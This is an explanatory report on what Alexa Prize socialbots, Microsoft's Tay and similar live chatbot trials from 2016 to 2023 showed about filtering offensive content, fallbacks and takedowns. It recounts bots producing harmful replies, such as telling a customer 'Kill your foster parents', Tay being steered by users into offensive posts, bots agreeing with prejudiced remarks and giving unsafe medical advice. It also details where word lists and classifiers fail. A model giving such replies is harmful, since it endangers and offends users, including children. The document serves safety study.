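# What live open-domain dialogue competitions taught about deploying conversational agents safely

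## What the live trials were, and the terms needed to follow them

An open-domain chatbot is a computer program that converses on whatever subject its user brings up. Unlike a task-oriented assistant, which does a job such as booking a flight or playing a song, it has no set task whose completion its makers can count as a success. A famous early example, Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA of 1966, imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions.

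Between 2017 and 2023, university teams and company laboratories let the public talk to ambitious chatbots that were still experimental. A live trial here means any such contest or research release. The longest series was the Alexa Prize, which Amazon announced in September 2016 as a 2.5-million-dollar competition for universities. Each team built a socialbot, a chatbot meant for open-ended social conversation, and Amazon offered it to the public through Alexa, the voice assistant in its Echo speakers. *Alexa Prize* (Khatri, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2018) gives the goal as a coherent, engaging 20-minute conversation with an average rating of at least 4 out of 5. *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (Fang, 2019) points out that many users said "let's chat" with no subject in mind, so a socialbot had to move the conversation forward itself.

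The first bots became available to the public on 8 May 2017. Amazon's software connected each user to one of 15 bots at random, and the bot introduced itself without naming its university. Afterwards the user could rate from one to five stars how they felt about speaking with it again. Ram, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Conversational AI*, reported more than 40,000 hours of conversation by November. Amazon ran four more contests, in 2018, 2019–20, 2021 and 2022–23, and promised a million-dollar research grant to the university whose team met the goal. No team met it, according to About Amazon's *Advancing the field of conversational AI with the Alexa Prize* for the first four contests and Amazon Science for the fifth.

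The early systems were far from the goal. Sounding Board, from the University of Washington, won the 2017 final with a score of 3.17 and conversations that averaged 10 minutes 22 seconds in front of judges. Conversations with ordinary users were shorter, and Khatri and colleagues found that half of them lasted no more than 1 minute 35 seconds by the end of that year's semi-finals.

### Why the public is a different test from the laboratory

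The live trials gave academic researchers real users, which few had ever had. Serban, Sankar and colleagues (2017) noted in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot*, which describes the Montreal entry, MILABOT, that most work in artificial intelligence ran on fixed datasets or simulations. Fang adds that in practice only companies with a nearly finished product could test at length on real users. A laboratory experimenter typically recruits adults, suggests a subject and can end the session. When people talk to a smart speaker at home, they pick the subject, and the organiser does not know who is in the room.

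The user is sometimes a child. An early version of Alana, the bot from Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh, read out a newspaper article with the words "Santa Claus is definitely dead". *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) uses the case to show that harm can depend on the audience. A list of swear words would not have caught it. Speech also makes age hard to judge. In a sample dialogue from *Sounding Board* (Fang, Cheng and colleagues, 2018), the bot asks about the user's day and gets the answer "I'm five". The researchers suspected a speech recognition error, presumably for "I'm fine". The bot replied that it was glad to hear it and offered to talk about robots, Batman or Superman, which would have suited a child or an adult.

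Other users are abusive. Dinan and colleagues cite an estimate that between 5 and 30 per cent of what users say to conversational systems is abuse, a range too wide to predict how much any one bot will receive. Some users also bring up medical questions, emergencies or thoughts of self-harm. People may be unusually open with chatbots about their mental health, though the evidence that Dinan and colleagues give for this is an announcement by the software company Oracle. Even a bot built to chat about films will sometimes get messages its builders never planned for.

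### Tay

Microsoft had already shown how quickly a public test could fail. On 23 March 2016 its research arm and its Bing search unit released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that imitated a good-natured young American woman. Within hours Tay was repeating users' messages and then generating racially and politically charged ones of its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Microsoft shut the bot down and blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse its commenting skills. Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* that Peter Lee, the company's head of research, had apologised by 25 March.

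Microsoft's explanation is a weak defence, because any bot open to the whole of Twitter will meet people who want to break it. In *An Ensemble Model with Ranking for Social Dialogue*, Papaioannou, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2017) cite Tay as an example of the pitfalls of learning directly from data. They built Alana from both hand-written rules and trained models, and most of the other 2017 teams also used hand-written templates for some replies.

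### One sentence on its way through a socialbot

Serban and colleagues illustrate MILABOT with an exchange in which the bot asks whether the user has pets and the user answers that they have two rabbits. The same example can illustrate the other bots, since most of them followed roughly the same sequence.

The first step was speech recognition, in which Amazon's software turned the sound into text and sent the bot a list of its best guesses, with a confidence score for each word. The teams never received the recording. If confidence fell below a threshold, MILABOT asked the user to repeat the sentence. The next step was language understanding, in which software identified what the user was doing (such as answering a question), what the sentence was about (such as rabbits) and, in many bots, whether the mood was positive or negative. A dialogue manager kept track of the conversation so far.

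Next, several response generators each proposed a candidate reply. A response generator could follow a script, retrieve existing text or use a language model. MILABOT had 22, which produced a mix of replies in the rabbit example. One set of templates produced "Hurrah! Two is a good number of rabbits." A fact generator gave the names for male and female rabbits. A retrieval model built on Reddit discussions of the news returned "bye doggie".

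The ranker is the component that chooses one reply from those proposed. MILABOT first looked for a priority reply, such as the fixed answer to a question about the bot's name, and if it found none, a trained selection model chose. Alana followed a fixed order, starting with the quiz game, then the news component if its reply stayed on the current story, and finally a scoring function.

Papaioannou and colleagues trained one version of that function on users' star ratings. They treated every reply in a conversation rated 4 or 5 stars as a good example, and every reply in a conversation rated 1 or 2 stars as a bad one. If a user rated a conversation highly despite an offensive reply, that reply entered the training data as a good example. The trained ranker averaged 3.28 stars over 272 conversations, and the hand-written one averaged 3.26 over 191. Papaioannou and colleagues took this as a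 sign that training on ratings works, but a difference of 0.02 stars over so few conversations could easily be chance.

A content filter is a word list or trained classifier that blocks unsuitable text, from the user or from the bot. Teams put it in different places:

- Alquist, from the Czech Technical University in Prague, checked the user's words. *Alquist* (2018) describes a search of each message for banned words. If the search found one, the bot refused to talk about that topic.
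- SlugBot, from the University of California, Santa Cruz, checked the candidate replies and dropped those with listed words. The team had to expand its list after discovering offensive content in Wikipedia, which, as *SlugBot* (2019) relates, it had thought a fairly benign source.
- Sounding Board checked twice. The team screened its stored material in advance, and removed even innocent phrases such as "your mother" that often turn up in insults. A last step then searched the finished reply, which might repeat the user's own words, and replaced any profanity with a random harmless noun. Fang and colleagues report that the effect was often humorous.

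None of these filters would have stopped "bye doggie", which is only nonsense. The ranker was meant to keep nonsense out. Speech synthesis then read the chosen reply aloud in Alexa's voice.

A fallback is the safe reply a bot gives when it has no good answer or a filter blocks its first choice. Alana's fallback was a random fun fact, so it might have told the user with two rabbits that Americans eat an estimated 18 acres of pizza a day. A redirection is a fallback that moves the conversation to another topic. If the user had brought up sex instead of rabbits, the bot would have suggested other things to chat about, as Amazon's guardrails for the contest required.

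Now suppose the user says that a little brother has swallowed the rabbits' medicine. Offering a fun fact would be inappropriate, and changing the subject would be dangerous. The bot needs escalation, which means either pointing the user to human help or alerting the people who run the bot. Fang's general diagram of a socialbot has blocks for speech recognition, language understanding, dialogue management, language generation, speech synthesis and a knowledge base, but none for escalation. A team could still script a reply that sent the user to a doctor, but only if somebody had thought of the case beforehand.

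Ram and colleagues describe Amazon software that monitored conversations for profane or offensive replies from the bots, deactivated any bot that produced one and notified its team. The bot then stayed offline for at least six hours. Removing a bot from service until its builders fix a fault is called a takedown. Because the monitoring responded to the bot's own language, it would not have caught the case of the child and the medicine.

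### Three ways for a conversation to go wrong

Five years after Tay, Dinan and colleagues sorted the safety failures of open-domain chatbots into three kinds. The following examples of each are invented.

In the instigator effect, also called the Tay effect, the bot itself produces harmful content. For example, a user asks for a joke about neighbours, and the bot tells one whose point is that immigrants steal. A list of swear words would not block the joke because it contains none, but a trained classifier might.

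In the yea-sayer effect, or ELIZA effect, the harmful content comes from the user, and the bot agrees with it or otherwise mishandles it. For example, a user says that women cannot be trusted with money, and the bot answers, "You have a point there." That reply is harmless on its own, so a filter that checks only the bot's replies won't block it.

The impostor effect occurs when a bot gives unsafe advice in a dangerous situation. For example, a user with chest pain might ask whether they can wait until morning to get help, and the bot might recommend a good night's sleep. Dinan and colleagues cite a real case from a study by Bickmore and colleagues. A participant on a strong opioid painkiller asked Siri, Apple's assistant, how many drinks they could have that evening. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m., and the participant concluded that it was safe to drink until then.

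Dinan and colleagues think that better data and modelling can reduce the instigator effect, but that the other two effects require a system to recognise a critical situation and act on it, for instance by consulting a human expert. They cite Cercas Curry and Rieser, who found that a model trained on filtered data produced less offensive output but still responded inappropriately to abuse. A team could therefore make its bot much politer without solving the other two problems.

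These categories can overlap. The instigator effect is named after Tay, but according to eWeek, Tay began by parroting its users, which is closer to the yea-sayer effect. The scheme also leaves out leaks of personal information and users' attachment to bots. Leaving out attachment matters for companion apps, because attachment is much of their appeal.

### The trials in order

The basic design remained in use after the first contest. *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Khatri, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2018) describes a second year with eight teams and over 60,000 hours of conversation, in which many bots again combined several response generators. *Further Advances in Open Domain Dialog Systems in the Fourth Alexa Prize* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that all nine teams in 2021 still generated several candidate responses and selected one. The fifth contest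 also had nine teams, and *Advancing Open Domain Dialog* (Johnston, Flagg and colleagues, 2023) reports that it added a prize for scientific innovation alongside the prize for the best conversations.

The winning scores were 3.17 in 2017, 3.1 in 2018, 3.81 in 2020 and 3.28 in 2021, with no steady rise. Emory NLP's *Alexa Prize Winner 2020* (2020) reports the 2020 score and lists the runners-up at 3.17 and 3.14, so Emory's bot scored well above both its own year's runners-up and the other years' winners. The panels of judges changed, so the scores are only roughly comparable.

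| Date | Live trial | Organiser | Users | What the trial rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–Nov 2017 | Alexa Prize, first contest | Amazon | Alexa customers, by voice | User ratings, then judges' scores; winner Sounding Board (Washington) |
| May–Nov 2018 | Alexa Prize, second contest | Amazon | Alexa customers, by voice | The same; winner Gunrock (California, Davis) |
| 2019–Aug 2020 | Alexa Prize, third contest | Amazon | Alexa customers, by voice | The same; winner Emora (Emory) |
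| Jan–Aug 2021 | Alexa Prize, fourth contest | Amazon | Alexa customers, by voice | The same; winner Alquist (Czech Technical University) |
| Dec 2022–Aug 2023 | Alexa Prize, fifth contest | Amazon | Alexa customers, by voice and screen | The same, plus a science prize; overall winner GauchoChat (California, Santa Barbara) |
| 2017–2020 | ConvAI and an interactive track of the Dialog System Technology Challenge | Academic researchers | Volunteers and paid testers, by text | Human ratings of the conversation |
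| From Aug 2022 | BlenderBot 3 | Meta | Adults in the United States, online | No prize; feedback for research |
| From Aug 2022 | AI Test Kitchen | Google | People who registered for access | No prize; feedback to the company |
| From Nov 2022 | ChatGPT | OpenAI | Anyone with an account | No prize; feedback to the company |
| From Feb 2023 | Bing Chat | Microsoft | People from a waiting list at first | No prize; feedback to the company |
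| From 2023 | Chai's contests | Chai Research | Users of its companion app | Users' preferences among the bots |

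## The first Alexa Prize contests, 2017–2018: offensive replies, a security breach and how Amazon responded

Users spent 40,000 hours talking to the 15 student bots between May and November 2017, and Khatri and colleagues note that people kept talking to the winning bots afterwards. When the 2018 bots launched, Amazon (2018) reported that nearly 3 million customers in the United States had spent more than 162,000 hours talking to the previous year's bots, an average of little more than three minutes each.

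Before the public launch, according to Ram and colleagues, Amazon ran a trial limited to its employees and gave each team report cards on, among other things, how well its bot handled profanity and controversial remarks. After the launch, Amazon sent more users to the bots with higher ratings, except in the semi-finals, when every bot got the same traffic. Bots with low ratings therefore reached fewer people, though a highly rated bot was not necessarily safe. The greeting at launch told users that they were trying a beta version and would meet a bot made by a university, but it did not warn them that the bot might be offensive.

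### The incidents that Reuters reported

Amazon's papers on the contests discuss offensive replies as a general problem. The main source for individual cases is Dastin (2018), *'Kill your foster parents'*, a Reuters investigation. Much of it is based on unnamed sources. Amazon confirmed that a security breach occurred but declined to discuss any particular offensive reply.

In 2017, a socialbot told a customer, "Kill your foster parents", the reply in Dastin's title. The customer posted a review on Amazon's website calling the episode "a whole new level of creepy". According to the unnamed sources, an internal investigation found that the bot had quoted a Reddit post without its context. Socialbots normally found replies this way, and several teams' software searched social media for a popular post that seemed relevant to the user's last remark. A customer who hears one line in Alexa's voice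 can't see the rest of the thread, which would show what the post was answering and whether it was a joke.

A word filter with "kill" on its list would have stopped the sentence, but it would also have stopped the bot from discussing *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Ram and colleagues found this trade-off when they tested word lists. A broad list flagged many harmless replies (poor precision), while a carefully chosen list missed many of the bad ones (poor recall).

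Dastin does not name the bot or report whether Amazon took it offline. Three people said that Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, had occasionally ordered staff to shut down a bot, but Dastin does not connect those orders to particular incidents. An Amazon spokesperson told VICE News that a socialbot "may accidentally ingest or learn from something inappropriate" on the internet. Nobody had chosen that post, but the risk was easy to foresee because the teams had connected their bots to large amounts of text that none of them had read. Amazon supplied some of that text, including readers' comments from *The Washington Post*.

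The second case has a better source, because the leader of the Heriot-Watt team, Papaioannou, described it to Dastin. The team had added guardrails to keep its bot, Alana, away from risky subjects, but Alana still recited the Wikipedia entry on masturbation to a customer. The bot's design suggests how this could happen. Papaioannou and colleagues describe a scripted component, Persona, with prepared replies for subjects such as sex. Such scripts work only when the user's words match a pattern written in advance. In an article for the Scottish technology publication Futurescot, Papaioannou mentions another component, Wikibot, which fetched information from Wikipedia about things that came up in conversation. If the customer's wording didn't match any of the scripted patterns, Wikibot could have supplied the answer.

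A word filter could have caught this reply while blocking few harmless ones, since "masturbation" seldom comes up in innocent small talk. But the word is a clinical term, so a list of only swear words would have missed it. Dastin reports no specific action by Amazon.

In the third case, which rests on an unnamed source, a bot described sexual intercourse using words such as "deeper". Dastin does not explain where the bot got the description. No practical word list could have blocked it, because people also use "deeper" about oceans and novels. The source thought it "almost impossible" to catch such a reply with machine learning. That is too pessimistic as a general claim, because a classifier can use the earlier turns of the conversation as evidence when judging a reply, but it was fairer about the tools of the time. In their report on the 2018 contest, Khatri and colleagues list context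 as an unsolved difficulty, and they trained that year's classifier on comments from internet forums. Again, Dastin reports no specific response from Amazon.

### The security breach of July 2018

The fourth incident was a security breach of one of the student-built bots, which Amazon discovered in July 2018. Dastin's sources said Amazon had traced the attack to China, though it was unclear who was responsible. The intruder had compromised a digital key that could have unlocked transcripts of the bot's conversations, but the transcripts did not include users' names. Amazon quickly disabled the bot and made the students rebuild it with extra security.

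Amazon acknowledged the event and said the attack had not affected any internal Amazon systems or "customer identifiable data". In the words Dastin quotes, the company did not confirm the link to China or the exposure of the key. Dastin does not report whether anyone used the key to read the transcripts.

Dastin does not say what technical weakness let the intruder in, but it is clearer why there was data to steal. A bot has to remember earlier turns to follow a conversation, and many teams kept that record in a cloud database, which anyone with the access credentials could read. Khatri and colleagues explain that the software kit Amazon gave teams in 2018 saved conversations turn by turn in such a database, partly so that developers could search them for faults.

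Amazon gave the teams a scrambled code for each user instead of a name, so that a bot could recognise returning users. Leaving out names protects users less than it seems to, because a name, school or illness they mentioned to the bot could still end up in the transcript. Amazon's assurance about identifiable data may be true of its customer records, but it is hard to see how the company could give the same assurance about everything people had said to a chatbot.

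### Heriot-Watt's experiment with Reddit

Dastin also reports that Heriot-Watt's bot developed "a nasty personality" when the team trained it on Reddit comments. The team's own paper gives a somewhat different history. Papaioannou and colleagues experimented with a sequence-to-sequence model, a neural network that composes a reply word by word instead of retrieving one, and trained it first on Twitter conversations. Its replies were interesting and mostly grammatical, but often offensive and political.

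To fix this, they then switched to Reddit, using just over 21,000 question-and-answer pairs of small talk without profanity. They also discarded replies with low confidence scores, choosing the cut-off by testing it on 100 sample remarks. They ran out of time and never deployed the final version of the model.

The published paper attributes the offensive replies to Twitter, while Dastin attributes them to Reddit. Both accounts could be true if the team had also tried unfiltered Reddit comments at some point. *Alana*, the team's longer report on its 2017 entry, mentions early problems with "inappropriate and boring utterances" from big datasets, which fits either account. Whether the text was filtered probably mattered more than which website it came from.

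The team also tried film subtitles as training data, but after filtering, too little remained to be much use for a model that writes its own replies. The team found that a word list was poor at identifying offensive subtitles, because profanity often depends on context, so it kept only films rated G in the US or U in Britain, meaning suitable for everyone. It then removed every reply that named a person or place, since such names made no sense outside the film.

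Clean data did not guarantee good behaviour either. In *#MeToo Alexa*, Cercas Curry and Rieser (2018) reported that their own model replied poorly to sexual harassment even though it was trained on filtered data. They took this as a sign that biased data does not cause such behaviour. That conclusion is too general, given what happened with the Twitter model.

Other teams had similar trouble with Reddit. According to a Verge feature on the 2018 contest, carried by MacSurfer (2018), a team from Brigham Young University found its Reddit-trained bot too "confrontational". The students set up a campus competition instead and collected conversations from their classmates. The team from Sweden's KTH Royal Institute of Technology avoided Reddit from the start because it would have had no control over the content. It used the slow method of paying workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace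 for small tasks, to write the bot's replies.

Heriot-Watt kept using Reddit. Khatri and colleagues report that the team collected posts for its 2018 bot from selected forums such as "Today I Learned", where people share surprising facts. Choosing forums is an easy way to control the tone, but a post may still be unsuitable for some listeners. Sounding Board made a mistake about Santa Claus similar to Alana's, with a joke from Reddit that called him "the most elaborate lie ever told".

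### How Amazon took a bot out of service

Under Amazon's takedown procedure, the students did most of the work. Ram and colleagues explain that the monitoring software at first looked for words on a list. When it caught a bot and Amazon deactivated it, users who said "let's chat" were connected to another bot. The system notified the team and sent reminders if necessary. The team then found and fixed the fault, tested the result and reactivated the bot. The six-hour wait was meant to leave time for this work.

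Amazon had built much of this system to deal with bots that crashed or stopped responding, and it put offensive bots through the same process. Amazon could remove one bot without closing the whole service, and students could bring their bot back without waiting for an Amazon engineer. But Ram and colleagues describe no step in which Amazon checked that the repair had worked, so a bot's return after the six-hour minimum pause was not evidence that it was safe.

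The procedure also began too late to protect the customer in the conversation, who had probably heard the offensive reply by the time the monitor could find it. A takedown could protect only later users, and only if the software detected the problem. A word list would have missed the sexual description and quite possibly the other two offensive replies. Dastin does not report whether the monitor detected the remark about foster parents, but the customer's public review gave Amazon another way to find out about it.

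Even a successful repair could leave other offensive material in place. If a bot quotes an offensive Reddit post, its builders can delete that post in minutes, but thousands of unchecked posts remain. Amazon therefore also urged the teams to clean their datasets and to filter candidate replies before the bot spoke. In 2017 it gave them its list of offensive words, and in 2018 it added a trained classifier, which several teams used.

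### Were the incidents rare?

Amazon told Dastin that such incidents were "quite rare", especially given that millions of customers had used the socialbots. Ram and colleagues wrote that their frequency "remained low" in 2017. Neither statement included a rate or a count of takedowns.

At this scale, a company could honestly call very different rates of offensive replies "rare", so the word means little without a number. Amazon said that the three finalists of 2018 held 1.7 million conversations between August and November. Khatri and colleagues give an average of 14.6 turns per conversation for that year's bots, which would make about 25 million replies. If one reply in a million was seriously offensive, customers heard about 25 of them in those months. If one in 100,000 was, they heard about 250.

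The closest published figure to a rate of inappropriate replies is the response error rate, which Ram and colleagues calculated from replies that trained analysts had labelled by hand. It doesn't show how often bots gave inappropriate replies, because it combines them with replies that were merely wrong or irrelevant. Naming the wrong baseball team counted the same as telling somebody to commit murder. The rate ranged from 20.8 to 28.6 per cent during the 2017 semi-finals, and the three finalists had brought it down to about 11 per cent by the final.

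Amazon could have produced a better figure, one more informative to the public than the word "rare", because its analysts labelled hundreds of thousands of randomly chosen exchanges. In a random sample of 200,000 replies, a rate of one offensive reply in 10,000 would produce about 20 cases. If the analysts had found none, Amazon could have stated with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate was below about one in 67,000.

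The students' experience suggests that takedowns were fairly ordinary for the teams. At the launch of the 2018 contest, the Sounding Board team warned the newcomers that their bots would say something offensive and that Amazon would take the bots offline. This is consistent with Amazon's claim, because each bot held so many conversations that an event can be rare per conversation and still happen to nearly every team. One of Dastin's sources said that Amazon accepted the risk of public blunders to test the technology in real life and improve Alexa faster.

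Rohit Prasad, Alexa's head scientist, was more candid than the company had been in its official statement. He told Dastin, "We are mostly reacting at this stage", though he thought this was progress on the year before. He said Amazon could not anticipate every problem because people's sensitivities change over time. His first remark fairly describes the takedown procedure. His explanation fits the known cases less well, since telling a customer to kill their foster parents would have been offensive at any time.

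## How Alexa Prize teams filtered replies and what they said instead, 2017–2021

Amazon could take a bot offline only after a customer had heard something offensive, so the teams had to prevent offence before the bot spoke. Over four contests, most of them came to use similar methods. They cleaned the text their bots drew on, checked what the user had said, limited what the bot could say on risky subjects, checked proposed replies and kept harmless replies in reserve.

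DREAM, a bot from the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, competed in 2019–20. *DREAM technical report for the Alexa Prize 2019*, by Kuratov, Yusupov and colleagues, gives an unusually complete account, describing more than 25 response generators with filters before and after them.

### Cleaning the source data

One of DREAM's response generators searched for a Reddit comment that suited the conversation. The team collected about 2 million comments and filtered them with its own classifier for toxic language and an Amazon tool that estimated, among other things, whether a reply was interesting and on topic. Only 80,000 comments, or 4 per cent, passed both filters. Many of the rejected comments may have been dull rather than offensive.

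A team could inspect a good part of 80,000 comments by hand, but Viola, the University of Southern California's bot, took in new material every day. Its software collected text from Reddit, the film database IMDb and *The Washington Post*, and removed profanity automatically (Cho, Shbita and colleagues, 2021, *Viola*). This kept the bot up to date, but meant it could use text that nobody on the team had read.

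Some developers also used user ratings to select good data. Hu and colleagues report that Amazon trained a reply-writing model for the 2021 contest on conversations it had selected partly by rating. DREAM reused lines from its own five-star conversations of the past month. It searched them for the line closest to what the user had just said and replied with the line that came next. If the closest line was the bot's, the next line was a user's, so DREAM could repeat one user's words to another. Tay had begun to go wrong by repeating users. As with Alana's ranker, selecting by rating could also let in an offensive line from an otherwise enjoyable conversation, so DREAM depended on its later filters to catch it.

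### Checking the user's words

DREAM compared the user's words with lists of profanity, inappropriate phrases and restricted topics, and a classifier checked for insults, threats and sexual talk. If the classifier detected any of these, or the user raised a restricted topic, the bot entered "safe mode", in which only a question-answering service and several scripted components could propose a reply. If the user asked for an opinion on a restricted topic, the question-answering service declined to give one and offered a fact about the topic.

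Safe mode reduced the risk that the bot would agree with an offensive remark (the yea-sayer effect) by limiting which components could answer. It helped only when DREAM's lists or classifier had flagged the remark.

Users raised risky subjects often enough to make filtering worthwhile. In *Tartan*, Larionov, Kaden and colleagues (2018) counted the subjects that users proposed to their Carnegie Mellon University bot. Sport came first with 145 requests, while sex had 41, and food and animals had 40 each.

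Eve, from Brigham Young University, had a more graded system. According to Khatri and colleagues in their report on the 2018 contest, the team divided its list of offensive words into three tiers:

- blatantly offensive words
- words that often appear near offensive language
- words that might offend a particular user, which the bot would discuss only with that user's permission

The middle tier covers words that aren't offensive themselves but can be warning signs, and the permission tier lets adults talk about adult subjects. But permission is a weak safeguard on a smart speaker, because people other than the one who gives it may be listening.

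### What word lists miss

SlugBot, Iris and Fantom ran their replies through a profanity checker before speaking them, which Khatri and colleagues call the standard approach. Swear words have few innocent uses, so blocking them rarely removes a harmless reply. To catch more offensive replies, a team has to add ordinary words that turn up in insults, such as "ugly" and "devil", and Khatri and colleagues found that these caused false alarms.

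In 2017, Ram and colleagues at Amazon had looked for a better filter by training statistical classifiers on sentences that people had labelled, using short sequences of words as clues. For profanity, the best classifier was more than 97 per cent accurate and caught 90 per cent of cases. For racially offensive replies, it was 96 per cent accurate and caught 70 per cent. For insults, it was still 93 per cent accurate but caught only 40 per cent. Accuracy can stay high even when a classifier misses many insults if most test sentences are harmless, because it is right every time it lets a harmless one through.

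Insults are hard to catch because they don't have to contain rude words. Ram and colleagues also listed sexual, violent and hateful replies as categories but gave no results for them. The offensive replies Reuters later reported, about foster parents and sex, fell into the violent and sexual categories respectively.

### The classifier of 2018

For the next contest, Amazon built a much larger classifier and supplied it through CoBot, a toolkit of ready-made parts that, according to Amazon, let the students spend more time on science and less on infrastructure. The difficulty was finding enough training data. Paying people to label millions of sentences would have been slow and expensive, and the existing labelled collections were small or came from a single website. Khatri, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Offensive Content in Open-domain Conversations using Two Stage Semi-supervision*,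 explain how they had software do most of the labelling:

1. They started with a list of about 800 offensive words and counted how often those words occurred in each of more than 5,000 Reddit forums. In the worst forum, nearly one word in ten was on the list.
2. They trained a preliminary classifier on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments that people had already labelled for toxicity.
3. From the worst forums they took 10 million comments as examples of offensive language. The preliminary classifier had given 7 million of these a probability above 0.8 of being offensive, and the other 3 million contained listed words.
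4. From the cleanest forums they took 10 million comments as harmless examples. These had no listed words and a probability below 0.3.
5. They trained a neural network on all 20 million. It read each sentence both forwards and backwards and labelled it sensitive or not.

The forums were ranked because one full of swearing probably also contains offensive remarks without swear words, and a network trained on its comments might learn to recognise those too.

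Khatri and colleagues tested the result on about 6,000 utterances from the first contest, 1,517 of which people had labelled as offensive. The table gives each filter's precision and recall on the offensive ones.

| Filter | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| List of about 800 words | 99.4% | 24.6% |
| Network trained on labelled Twitter posts | 49.2% | 65.3% |
| Network trained on labelled Wikipedia comments | 99.5% | 41.0% |
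| Network trained on the worst and cleanest forums, without the preliminary classifier | 85.4% | 85.4% |
| Network trained on the 20 million selected comments | 90.1% | 92.0% |

Almost everything the word list flagged was offensive, but it missed more than 1,100 of the 1,517 offensive utterances. The final network missed about 120.

Amazon's main comparison of the final network and the word list used F1, a score that combines precision and recall and is high only when both are. The network scored 95.5 and the list 63.0, but Amazon does not seem to have averaged the two scores in the same way. The 95.5 matches an average over offensive and harmless utterances, weighted by the number of each, and the list would score about 76 if averaged that way. For offensive utterances alone, the published precision and recall give an F1 of about 91 for the network and 39 for the list. The network was clearly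 better by either method, and its lead on offensive utterances was larger than its lead in Amazon's main comparison.

One test sentence, "Santa claus is the most elaborate lie ever told", closely matches the joke that Sounding Board had told. Of the five filters, only the final network flagged it. Khatri and colleagues report that the networks trained on forum comments could also detect "Jerusalem is the capital of Israel". They think these networks had learned that certain combinations of words tend to occur in sensitive discussions. Those patterns are useful, but they don't show whether a child is listening, and a filter that relies on them might still miss Alana's differently worded "Santa Claus is definitely dead". It could also block the sentence about Jerusalem in a geography quiz. Every filter failed to detect sarcasm, including the final network, which passed "You've done so well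 for someone with your education level."

The test was also easier than filtering the bots' replies. The examples that Khatri and colleagues print, such as "you're stupid" and "tell me something dirty", look like things people say to a bot, and the median length was four words. Replies retrieved from Wikipedia or Reddit are usually longer and less blunt, so the scores are better evidence about filtering what users say than what bots say.

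### What the teams used instead

Several teams adopted Amazon's classifier, but others built their own. Tartan's team trained one on Reddit comments, using the site's "controversial" score, which is high when a comment gets many votes both for and against it. The score was free and covered a huge amount of text, but it measures disagreement rather than offensiveness. A claim that one games console is better than another can score high without offending anybody, and a racist comment in a racist forum may score low because readers there approve of it.

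Larionov and colleagues explain that Tartan's scripted replies skipped the main filter because the team had written them to be suitable. That is reasonable for fixed sentences, but the scripts could also pull in text from other response generators, and the bot treated the result as a scripted reply. On that description, a line from a database could have reached the user without passing the main filter.

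Three years after Amazon introduced its classifier, Cho and colleagues, the team behind Viola, stopped using it because they found it too sensitive and often wrong. It flagged "i kicked his butt in Mario Kart" and the meaningless "justin you" as offensive. They replaced it with Detoxify, a free classifier that did better in their own tests, and used it on both the user's words and the candidate replies.

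Amazon largely agreed with the complaint. Hu and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that the classifier, which ran alongside a word list, produced too many false alarms on listed words and performed far worse than the best available models. They were replacing it with RoBERTa, a large language model they had trained further to recognise offensive text. They searched past conversations for remarks that human labellers had marked offensive but the model had missed, and retrained it on those. This raised its F1 on Wikipedia comments by 6 per cent.

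DREAM's classifier, Detoxify and Amazon's new model were all trained on the collection of Wikipedia comments that Amazon had used in 2018 to select its 20 million examples. A second filter helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first, but filters trained on the same comments, written by people arguing over encyclopedia articles, are likely to miss some of the same things.

### How many bad replies still get through

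An invented example shows what these percentages mean at the scale of the contest. Suppose that the bots take 10 million turns, and that one in 1,000 of the replies they are about to give is offensive. That makes 10,000 offensive replies. The number that reach users is

turns × share of replies that are offensive × (1 − recall).

With a recall of 92 per cent, the final network would miss 10,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.08, or 800, of the replies it should block. The word list, with a recall of 24.6 per cent, would miss 7,540. Ten million turns is a realistic number, since Gabriel, Liu and colleagues report tens of millions of interactions in the 2019–20 contest in *Further Advances in Open Domain Dialog Systems in the Third Alexa Prize*. The rate of one in 1,000 is a guess, and the calculation assumes that the filters do as well on the bots' replies as they did in Amazon's test.

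The same example helps explain the false alarms. In the test, the network wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of harmless utterances. At that rate, it would block about 300,000 of the nearly 10 million harmless replies in the example, compared with roughly 10,000 for the word list. Only about 3 per cent of the replies it blocked would be offensive, compared with 90 per cent of the utterances it flagged in the test. The share is lower because almost none of the replies in the example are offensive, whereas a quarter of the test utterances were. A team that switched from the list to the network would block more than 40 extra harmless replies for each extra offensive one it stopped. That may well be worth it, but only if the bot has a decent alternative reply.

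### What the bots said instead

DREAM's fallback replies came from a component called Dummy Skill, which proposed one on every turn in case nothing else was usable. It held more than 6,500 facts and tips from Reddit and 1,800 questions from human conversations Amazon had collected. It searched for one related to the current topic, so the reply could seem like something the bot had just remembered. DREAM gave these replies low confidence scores, so the bot normally used them only when the alternatives were bad or blocked.

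Dummy Skill could also ask a question that led to one of the team's scripts. Teams often redirected users this way, which pulled conversations towards the subjects they had prepared best, most often films. Gabriel and colleagues report that films accounted for 37 per cent of interactions with the 2018 winning bot, which Amazon kept running for comparison in 2020, and 5 to 20 per cent of those with that year's finalists.

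Users seemed to dislike abrupt changes of topic. Khatri and colleagues found that these went with lower ratings, and they criticised many teams for relying on them. The changes themselves may not have caused the low ratings, because a bot often changes the subject when it has failed to understand, which also annoys users. Still, a team that wanted high ratings had a reason to avoid unnecessary blocks.

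Changing the topic might do less harm if the new topic is better chosen. The Iris team tried predicting which topic each user would like. Returning users gave the personalised version an average of 4.02 stars and the ordinary version 2.80, but only 52 of them rated the ordinary one. New users rated the ordinary version higher, at 3.65 to 3.22, perhaps because the bot knew too little about them to predict their interests. The DREAM team used a simpler remedy: the bot finished the old topic and introduced the new one in the same reply, which Kuratov and colleagues thought made the change less annoying.

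### Why scripts stayed in charge

By 2020, neural networks could write fluent replies, but most teams still relied on scripts and retrieved text. Scripts were safer in that the team could read every fixed line before a customer heard it. They were also fast. Tartan didn't run its other response generators when a script had an answer, whereas Viola's large models sometimes took so long that the bot hit a 20-second limit.

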